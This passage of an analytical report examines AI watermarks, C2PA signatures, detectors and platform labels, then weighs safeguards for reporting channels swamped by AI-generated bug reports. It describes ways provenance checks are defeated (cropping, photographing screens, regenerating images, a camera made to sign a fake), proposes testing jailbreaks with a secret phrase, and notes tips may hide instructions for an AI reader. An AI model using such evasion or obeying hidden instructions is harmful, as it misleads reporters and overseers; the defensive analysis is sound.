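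Google admits that SynthID can raise false alarms but calls them very rare. In DeepMind's test of a related version of SynthID, the detector found 99.72% of watermarks even under the harshest alterations, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures. People make about a million SynthID checks a day. If half of the files checked had no watermark and the error rate were the same, the detector would wrongly flag about 500 files a day.

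Positive results also need care because they cover edited files as well as invented ones. An employee might photograph a real whiteboard at an AI company and ask ChatGPT to blur a colleague's face. The edited photo could then carry the same watermark as a complete fake. Someone who wanted to discredit the original could deliberately put it through an AI editor, spread the marked copy and invite people to test it. The employee's best defence would be to produce the original file.

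Removing a watermark can be easy. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), which represents public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector for its own watermark missed some of the company's AI images after cropping. Meta replied that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Researchers have also removed several invisible watermarks by having a second image model redraw the picture with tiny changes.

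How informative a negative result is depends on who made the fakes. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 pictures, 20 of them AI fakes. If the forgers carelessly left a watermark on ten of the fakes, the detector catches those ten, and ten of the other 90 pictures (11%) are fake. If all 20 fakes came from a tool that adds no watermark, the detector catches none, and 20% of the pictures it passes are fake. Watermarks therefore work against careless people such as the delivery-app hoaxer, whose badge carried one, but do little against a competent intelligence service.

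Text is harder to mark than images because it has no pixels to adjust. OpenAI's method, called textGrain, nudges the model's choice of words into a pattern that a detector can look for. In October OpenAI announced that it would add the pattern to ChatGPT's text in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's test results. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector recognised about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. It did much worse on mathematics, where word choice is more limited. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

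Most reporters lack access to even these modest abilities. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

### Detectors that guess

AI detectors work without a mark by looking for traces that AI tends to leave, such as unusual patterns in an image or typical phrasing in a text. They estimate how likely it is that AI made the item, and they can miss a fake or label a real item as fake.

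The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (March 2026) reported that detectors recognised real images better than fake ones and struggled with real photographs altered with AI. Most failed to flag a doctored picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. Honest sources' pictures usually pass, but a pass is weak evidence that a picture is authentic, because doctored ones can pass too.

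Text detectors have similar trouble. According to the Reuters Institute, one called Pangram often scores better than its rivals in independent tests, but it can miss text from models that haven't had the usual final training. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has reworked to sound human. It was not unusual for free detectors to disagree about the delivery-app post, or for two detectors to pass Margaux Blanchard's article as human-written.

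Reporters told Schellmann and colleagues that a 70% confidence rating from a detector doesn't help them much. They have to decide whether to publish, and they can't explain to readers where the number came from. A detector's result can be a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't prove that the evidence is real or fake.

### One newsroom's signed photographs

A signed record is useful only if it stays attached to the file, and files pass through many programs before they reach a reader. Schellmann and colleagues describe an unnamed news organisation that tried to keep the records on its photographs. The software it used to import pictures stripped the records, and the organisation had to persuade the software's maker to fix this. In July 2026 its publishing system still didn't support the C2PA standard, so it removed the records at publication and readers couldn't see them.

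A newsroom's staff can check where a photograph came from, but its readers have to trust the newsroom. This is less of a problem for courts and regulators, because they can ask the newsroom for the original file if they doubt a published photograph.

Publishing the full record could also endanger people. It may include a location, which could lead to an anonymous source or a reporter, and authoritarian governments might use camera details to track the person carrying the camera. Some news organisations deliberately send photographers to dangerous places with cameras that lack C2PA. Their pictures then appear without a record next to signed pictures from safer places, and readers could take the missing record as a sign of fakery.

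### The Nikon that signed a fake

A signature is only as trustworthy as the device that makes it. Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, the electronic document used to verify its signatures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature on the fake. Another approved tool rejected it, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, out of concern for users' privacy.

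Privacy also explains a weakness in Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. The phone leaves the location outside the protected part of the file so that people can delete it later, but this also lets a forger insert a false one. When Golaszewski and colleagues did so, a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They propose extra signatures that would let people remove a location but not insert a false one. They also replaced the time stamp on a signed picture, and no tool detected the change.

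Some genuine records later fail provenance checks. A picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Investigations can easily last longer than a year. Walter Huang's family settled with Tesla six years after his death.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. They object to how the standard uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, and a version released in January adopted some of their suggestions. Getting a camera to sign a fake takes far more skill than generating an employee badge, so a valid signature deserves some weight. However, a forger might be able to get a correctly signed photograph without breaking any security, by photographing an AI picture on a good screen. The EBU's test suggests that the AI picture's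 watermark might not survive this.

### Do social media platforms keep and show the marks?

Most people see pictures on social media, where platforms promise to read the marks and label AI content. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, tested this in 2025 by posting 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools in September, though they could upload only the eight videos to YouTube.

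| Platform | Labelled in March (Indicator) | Labelled in September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | – | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be chance, but the two tests used different AI tools, which could explain part of it. Overall, the platforms labelled 61% of the September uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried a mark that free tools could read.

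Some failures occur because companies use different systems. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that Meta's AI tool puts its mark in a part of the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't check. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of the same pictures.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also re-downloaded their files where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the marks, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own. This is independent evidence that watermarks outlast attached records.

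Labels were less common on the fakes that people actually posted. The researchers identified 43 deepfakes among posts about subjects such as war and floods, and only 14 (33%) had a platform's label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in their full sample had a median of 160,000 views.

A platform can also label a real picture as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 platforms said they label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal a wrong label. If someone posted a genuine video of a self-driving car hitting a cyclist and the platform labeled it as AI-made, the car's maker could cite the label to deny that the video was real.

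### Do labels help people judge what is true?

A label describes a post's origin, but readers may take it as a comment on whether the post is true. In a 2026 study in the Journal of Science Communication, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang had 433 people rate the credibility of science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 had written all the posts, some correct and some based on debunked rumours. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that labelling a post as AI-generated made people believe true posts less and false posts more. Credibility ratings for true posts fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

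Among people who disliked AI, the label lowered ratings of true posts even further and raised ratings of false posts less. Perhaps some of the other participants treated AI as an authority on science, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment ran in early 2024, when AI-written posts were less familiar.

In the American experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed people short AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, whether they were attributed to an AI, a human expert or no one. More than 90% of participants believed the labels. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) notes that the texts were factual and logical, which may have kept readers from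 being as suspicious as they usually are of AI. The label also described the AI as an expert in US policy, which labels on real platforms don't do.

Neither experiment suggests that labels help people separate true claims from false ones. Labelling some AI content may also make people more willing to believe misleading AI content without a label, according to research cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues. If platforms label only a third of risky deepfakes, people could become more willing to believe the other two thirds.

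### Marking and labelling laws

The EU and California have passed laws requiring some of these marks. In 2025, California delayed the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Mark all output so that machines can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
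| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that make deepfakes with AI, except for purely personal purposes | Disclose visibly that AI made them | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file, and not knowingly strip it | January 2027 |
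| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of new cameras and recorders | Let users attach a record of the device and the time | January 2028 |

A voluntary code of practice accompanies Article 50 and includes standard EU icons for labels. The European Commission published guidelines in July on what counts as a deepfake. A realistic picture of an invented event can qualify if the event could plausibly have happened, but routine edits such as cropping don't make a photograph a deepfake.

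California requires hidden marks only in audiovisual content, as *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes, so they don't help an agency that receives thousands of suspicious emails. The EU's marking duty also covers text, which is why OpenAI is watermarking ChatGPT's output there. But the EU's exception for personal use may exempt many people who post deepfakes on social media from having to disclose them. European platforms have no direct duty to label deepfakes either, because the Digital Services Act only lists labelling as one way to reduce risks.

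Early compliance was patchy. In August, Indicator found that seven AI companies appeared to have no public detection tool, apparently in breach of the law. Of the tools that other companies offered, only one recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

The most promising of these rules may be California's ban on stripping provenance data, which addresses the main failure that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. But all the laws depend on the maker of the AI tool adding a mark. A forger can run a freely available model on a private computer and switch the marking off.

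### What marks can do for AI oversight

Marks are most useful to overseers who want to know which company's tool made a harmful picture. A signed record or a watermark could identify some of the developers that the AI Incident Database lists as unknown. In the September test, pictures from Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT all carried signed records, so an investigator with the original file could have identified the tool. But identifying developers this way would introduce a new bias into the database. Companies that mark their output reliably would be named in more incidents, while those that don't would stay anonymous, so a careless reader could conclude that the companies with reliable marks were more dangerous.

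Marks could also settle some arguments about recordings. If the organisers of the 2016 conference had signed their video of Musk, Tesla could have checked in minutes whether anyone had altered it. Signing is riskier for an employee who secretly films a dangerous product test. It would help to rebut a claim that the video was AI-generated, but the time and camera model in the record could help the employer identify them.

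Provenance marks help much less with leaked documents. Anyone can remove the marks from a memo by retyping it. Finding a mark wouldn't show that the memo was forged, either, because managers also write real memos with ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public tool can check PDFs, but the tool looks for signs that OpenAI's products processed the file, and an honest source might have used ChatGPT to black out names. Bug reports have the same problem. Both real and false reports to curl now involve AI, so even a perfect AI detector wouldn't help curl's maintainers decide which to read first.

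Email is a partial exception. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages to prevent spam, and the signature can later show that a leaked email is unaltered. In 2022 two security experts used such signatures to authenticate thousands of emails from a copy of Hunter Biden's laptop for The Washington Post. But the check requires the complete original message, which normally includes the recipient's address, and that address may be the whistleblower's.

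If signed pictures become normal, companies may find it easier to dismiss unsigned ones. C2PA doesn't want people to trust unsigned files less as a rule, but when it addresses whether they should distrust a file without a record, its answer begins with "Maybe." Insiders have some of the best reasons to remove a record, because it could identify them. A newspaper can reduce this problem by checking the source's original file in private, deleting the details that identify the source, and publishing the picture with its own signature. Readers can then confirm that the picture came from the newspaper, but they still have to trust the newspaper's account of where it got the picture.

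## Which safeguards keep a reporting channel both open and credible?

A provenance mark may show which tool made a picture, but it doesn't help a bug-report team decide which of fifty new messages to open first. People who run reporting channels have therefore tried other safeguards, such as demanding proof, limiting how much one person can send, checking who the senders are and having more people read the reports. A good safeguard stops a lot of false material while shutting out few genuine reporters. Closing the channel fails that test because nobody can report anything. Most of the evidence comes from software security, where companies repeatedly changed their rules in 2026, and some of it doesn't apply to AI oversight.

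### Proof that staff can check quickly

Google has paid outsiders between $100 and $31,337 for finding flaws in its open-source software (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). In March 2026, the company complained of a "massive surge" in AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, while others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run.

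CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes Google's response: "we will now require higher-quality proof". This sets a standard of proof that a report written with AI could meet, although the article treats it as a ban on AI-generated reports. According to daily.dev, Google would accept a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz or a merged patch. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. A merged patch is a correction that a project's maintainers have already added to their code.

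A computer can rerun an OSS-Fuzz test in moments. A merged patch is also strong evidence, but a maintainer has to review it first, so the rule moves some of the checking from Google's staff to maintainers, who may be just as busy. It also excludes anyone who can find a flaw but can't write a good fix.

Despite the new rule, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves on 1 October. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that "the vast majority" of a rising number of automated submissions were not valid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but did not promise to reopen the programme then. It still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as unsafe settings where it stores code.

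An automated sender can ignore a proof requirement without penalty, and staff then have to open the report to discover that the proof is missing or invented. However, Google's rule applied only to some reports, and without it Google might have received even more bad ones. The suspension also shows that slop has not disappeared everywhere, although it faded at curl. Curl no longer pays for reports, while Google was still paying, which fits the suspicion that payment encourages people to submit guesses.

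SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google now prefers short Chrome bug reports containing a reproducer and little else, because AI has made long explanations effortless to write.

Apple built a better test into its operating systems in November 2025. Each time a device starts, it stores some random numbers, called Target Flags, in a fixed part of its memory. A researcher who claims to control another program must make that program crash in a way that involves one of these numbers, for example by forcing it to read from an address the number specifies. An engineer can quickly see from the crash log how much control the researcher gained. A chatbot could invent a log, but the report must also include a program that causes the crash, and Apple can run it on a machine with different numbers.

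Target Flags do well on both tests, since they are hard to fake and get honest researchers paid sooner, but they cover only some kinds of flaw. For the rest, Apple asks for a detailed written analysis, which AI can imitate much more easily.

An AI company could adapt the idea to jailbreaks by giving a chatbot a harmless secret phrase, protecting the phrase with the same safeguards as dangerous information, and changing it every day. A researcher who extracted the phrase would have proved that the safeguards failed, and a computer could confirm the match immediately. This wouldn't help someone reporting that a hiring tool discriminates or that managers ignored a failed safety test. An insider who knows about the failed test may have no document, or none that is safe to send, so a newspaper that demanded proof with the first message would lose some of its best sources.

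### Apple's cap and the macOS flaw

In June 2026, Apple also capped how many new reports a researcher could have open at once and imposed a 30-day wait on anyone who reached the limit, according to Financial Times findings summarised in MacDailyNews' *Apple limits bug bounty programs as it struggles to keep pace* (2026). Researchers could ask for a higher limit.

Apple's cap on bug bounty submissions affected Bynario, an Italian security company with seven staff. Bynario sent Apple eight reports in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in the Mac's operating system in three weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario sent five reports before reaching the limit, but TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* reports that Apple's system blocked five.

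Both articles say the cap delayed a report of a serious flaw. TechSpot traces the flaw to Screen Sharing, which lets people view and control a Mac from another computer. Someone with permission to view the screen could read protected files and eventually take full control of the machine. TechSpot values the attack at up to $200,000 on the black market.

Apple contacted Bynario because of the newspaper's reporting, according to 9to5Mac. On 6 August, soon after the story appeared, Apple released an unscheduled fix for another Screen Sharing flaw and credited Bynario's founder with finding it, as the security company Iru noted. It isn't clear whether the cap had delayed that report too. Bynario could have asked for a higher limit, but a safeguard will fail less well-connected people if its exception works best after the Financial Times calls.

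How many false reports a per-person limit stops depends on how many people send them. Suppose 1,000 false reports arrive and the limit is five per person. If ten people sent 100 each, only 50 get through, but if 1,000 people sent one each, all of them do. The ten heavy senders can also get around the limit by opening more accounts.

A cap on open reports may favour bad researchers over good ones. Staff can close an obviously false report in a day, which frees the sender to try again, whereas a real one may stay open for months while engineers write a fix. Apple could avoid this by not counting confirmed reports towards the limit, and by raising a researcher's limit each time it confirms one. If Apple had also raised limits for reports it confirmed before the cap began, Bynario would probably have started with a higher limit, since one of its 2025 reports had already led to a fix.

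A cap on reports makes users less safe only if it holds back a real report that staff would otherwise have reached sooner. A commentator at 9to5Mac objects to any cap because attackers don't have one, which is true, but a report sitting unread in a queue doesn't stop attackers either.

### What would a deposit do?

Some people would rather make senders pay a deposit and get it back if their report is real. Let q be the chance that staff accept the report, R the reward, d the deposit and c the cost of preparing the report. Someone who cares only about money will send it when

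qR − (1 − q)d > c.

The largest deposit worth risking is therefore (qR − c) ÷ (1 − q). The table applies this formula to a reward of $500, with made-up values for the other variables.

| Sender | Chance of acceptance | Cost of preparing the report | Largest deposit worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 1% | $1 | $4 |
| Spammer with a better tool | 10% | $1 | $54 |
| Careful researcher | 60% | $200 | $250 |
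| Careful researcher whose valid reports staff reject a third of the time | 40% | $200 | $0 |

A $10 deposit would stop the first spammer and hardly trouble the careful researcher. But the right amount rises as tools improve, and the researcher has to trust the staff's judgement. If staff reject a third of valid reports, for example by classing real flaws as ordinary bugs, the researcher can't afford any deposit.

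The channel could return the deposit for honest mistakes and keep it only when a report is careless. If the careful researcher had a 2% chance of losing the money, even a $4,000 deposit would be worth risking. But the staff would then have to judge how careful each sender had been and argue with those who disagreed.

Deposits don't suit whistleblowers. A newspaper normally pays them nothing, so R is zero and the left side of the formula can't be positive. Taken literally, the formula implies that they would never write, even without a deposit. Many do write because they care about exposing the problem, but a deposit gives them one more reason not to. Paying it by card would also create a record of their name.

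Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has rejected a simpler entry fee, at least for now. Stenberg argued in January that charging people in many countries is complicated, and that refunds and complaints would create more work. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real problems. A refundable deposit would make the payment and refund problems worse, because refunds would be routine. Some bounty programmes for cryptocurrency software do take deposits, but their participants already have digital wallets. It was easier for curl, a volunteer project, to end its rewards.

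### Knowing the sender without knowing the name

Staff can save time by first reading reports from people who have been right before. HackerOne, the website that handles curl's reports, records each researcher's results, but Stenberg found that this and the other available settings did not keep out the slop. He would like to limit how often people can report and require accounts to be a certain age before they can submit reports.

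The researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained in 2001 that if people can drop a bad name and start again with a new one, a community has to distrust all newcomers because any of them could be a returning cheat. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. *From Reviewers' Lens*, the 2025 study of why companies reject bug reports, found that researchers with better reputations tended to get more favourable decisions in borderline cases.

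It is safer to use a reporter's reputation to decide what to read first than to decide what to reject. A channel with 60 staff hours a week could reserve 15 for randomly chosen reports from unknown reporters. Each unknown reporter would then have some chance of being read every week, and staff could estimate how many real reports they would miss if they read only those from people they know.

Newspapers often can't judge sources by reputation because their best source may write only once and anonymously. Many use SecureDrop, a free submission system that the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. The source connects through Tor, a network that hides a computer's address by relaying messages through several other computers. SecureDrop gives the source a random code name, which they can use to return and read the reporter's questions. Journalists open the files on a computer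 that stays offline. In 2025 The Guardian and the University of Cambridge launched a related system inside the newspaper's app. Every copy of the app regularly sends dummy messages, so an employer watching the network can't tell which users are writing to a reporter.

Anonymous submission systems such as SecureDrop shut out few sources, but they stop almost no false material. The delivery-app hoaxer, who used Signal, could have used SecureDrop just as easily. These systems do help with checking, because they let a frightened source keep answering questions.

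Cryptography can also provide some evidence of who a source is. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes ring signatures, which a signer creates using their own secret key and the public keys of everyone in a chosen group. Anyone can then confirm that a member of the group signed the message, but can't tell which one. An engineer at an AI company could sign as one of 200 employees whose public keys are online, without asking the others. A reporter would know that the message came from one of the 200, whereas a badge could be forged. The engineer could still be wrong about the facts, and few sources or reporters know how to use the method.

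For public comments, the bigger problem is one sender pretending to be thousands. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which prove that a sender is a distinct real person without revealing their name. One possible design works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
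2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the person comments on a proposed rule, the phone combines the key with the agency's name to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential.
4. The agency accepts one comment per pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at that agency and a different one elsewhere, so agencies can't compare records to follow people around.

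Credentials would also make bans work, because a banned bug reporter couldn't return under a new name without another credential. But people can sell or lend credentials. In 2023, buyers in China could reportedly pay $30 or less for an account that Worldcoin, a company that scans people's eyes, had verified in another country. At $30 each, the accounts needed to fake 20,000 comments would cost $600,000. That would deter most campaigns, unless they could persuade people to lend their credentials for free.

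Adler and colleagues also warn that some people would struggle to get a credential, that people might speak less freely, and that issuers could become too powerful. Users may also be hard to satisfy. When Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma interviewed 23 people in the US and the EU in 2025, participants suggested repeated biometric checks and government supervision of issuers, both of which might frighten a whistleblower. Agencies could offer credentials as an alternative to giving a name, and newspapers shouldn't require them. Even a perfect credential shows only that a person sent the message, not that the person wrote it or that it is true.

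### More and faster readers

AI can also help staff process reports. Apple uses it to sort them, though a person still has to confirm each security problem. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published how often its AI tools wrongly rank a real report as unimportant.

*From Reviewers' Lens* tested language models, including GPT-5, on 9,942 public bug reports, 1,400 of which companies had rejected as invalid. The models were accurate overall but accepted too many invalid reports. High accuracy means little here, since a program that accepted every report would have been right 86% of the time. Accepting invalid reports is safer than rejecting real ones, but it saves staff less work. Newer models may well do better, and most of the study's reports predate the flood.

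A company can estimate how many real reports its AI wrongly closes by checking a random sample. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a month, AI closes 3,000 of them, and engineers read a random 150 of those. If none of the 150 is real, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the closed reports were real, which could still mean losing up to 60 real reports a month. At an hour per report, this check takes one engineer about a month. A company that can't spare an engineer should use AI to run reproducers and group duplicates, and leave rejections to people.

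A reporter who pastes a leaked OpenAI memo into ChatGPT has sent it to OpenAI. A newsroom can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. A tip may also contain hidden instructions meant to influence the AI that reads it, so a newsroom shouldn't let AI discard tips without human review.

Hiring more people to triage reports is harder than it sounds, because the work takes skill and surges in submissions arrive faster than anyone can train new staff. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Ellis complains that outsiders consider triage easy and expect more staff to fix the problem.

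Google, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI have given $12.5 million to help open-source projects cope, daily.dev reports. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation will manage the money and give maintainers AI triage tools. Contrast Security estimates that reviewing one scan's findings costs $128,000, so the whole fund would cover human review of fewer than 100 such scans. Better tools are therefore a more realistic use of the money than human reviewers, although someone still has to write and test the fixes.

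### Is restricting intake the wrong fix?

Ellis thinks companies that limit reports are addressing the wrong part of the problem. A flaw is a risk whether or not anyone has time to read about it, and turning away the person who found it leaves users exposed. He wants companies to fix the overloaded middle of the process and teach researchers to send better reports. He accepts restrictions as a temporary measure but calls them a "bandaid" in the long run. Ellis helped build the business of handling such reports, so he has an interest in keeping channels open, but he also accepts some of the blame for an industry that competed on volume.

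Problems later in the process, when flaws are being fixed, support his view. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says that vulnerabilities found by AI inside and outside Google have left Google "completely overwhelmed" and are affecting how it handles Android fixes, Keverenge reports. Closing a reporting form doesn't reduce the number of flaws Google finds itself.

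Still, a temporary closure can do less harm than it seems to. In the junk flood modelled earlier, staff were four weeks behind after a month, so a new report would have waited four weeks. If the channel instead closed for four weeks while staff cleared the backlog, someone who came back on the day it reopened would have waited just as long and would get attention at once. The harm comes when people don't come back or an emergency can't wait. The backlog will also start growing again on the day the channel reopens, unless something else has changed.

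Curl's pause in July was a reasonable use of this idea, because it had an end date and exhausted maintainers needed a rest. Nextcloud, a software company, also paused its bounty in April and hoped to relaunch it. Google's suspension is harder to judge before the promised update, but some researchers can still report through its other programmes. A company that restricts reports should set an end date, keep accepting emergency reports, and use the time to improve triage. An AI company has less excuse for closing a channel for safety warnings, because it can afford more people to read them than a volunteer project can and has a stronger incentive to avoid bad news.

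### Matching safeguards to channels

Incident databases can keep out most invented reports by requiring a published source, but they also need to correct entries that go out of date. On 15 May, the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) recorded the flood of bug reports as an AI incident. Its AI-written summary names curl among the organisations struggling with fake and low-quality reports, although by then curl's problem was that it received too many good ones.

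| Safeguard | Bug reports | Incident reports | Leaks | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Require a test that a computer can rerun | Require a published or official source | Ask after first contact, not before | Don't require it for opinions |
| Volume limit | Raise it after each confirmed report | Exempt reliable regular contributors | Little use, since many insiders write once | One comment per person |
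| Deposit | Possible where rewards are high | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Reputation | Use it to order the queue, with time reserved for strangers | Useful for regular contributors | Don't require it | Avoid |
| Secure anonymous submission | Offer it to insiders | Offer it to insiders | Essential | Rarely needed |
| Personhood credential | Useful for enforcing bans | Optional | Never require it | Most useful here, as an alternative to giving a name |
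| AI-assisted triage | Run tests and group duplicates | Find duplicates, with an editor deciding | Use only on the newsroom's own computers | Group similar comments and arguments |
| More staff | Pay people to fix flaws as well as read reports | Pay editors to correct old entries | Pay reporters to follow up unknown sources | Pay staff to contact a random sample of senders |
| Temporary closure | Only with an end date and an emergency route | Delay new entries if necessary, but keep accepting reports | Avoid | Extend the deadline instead |
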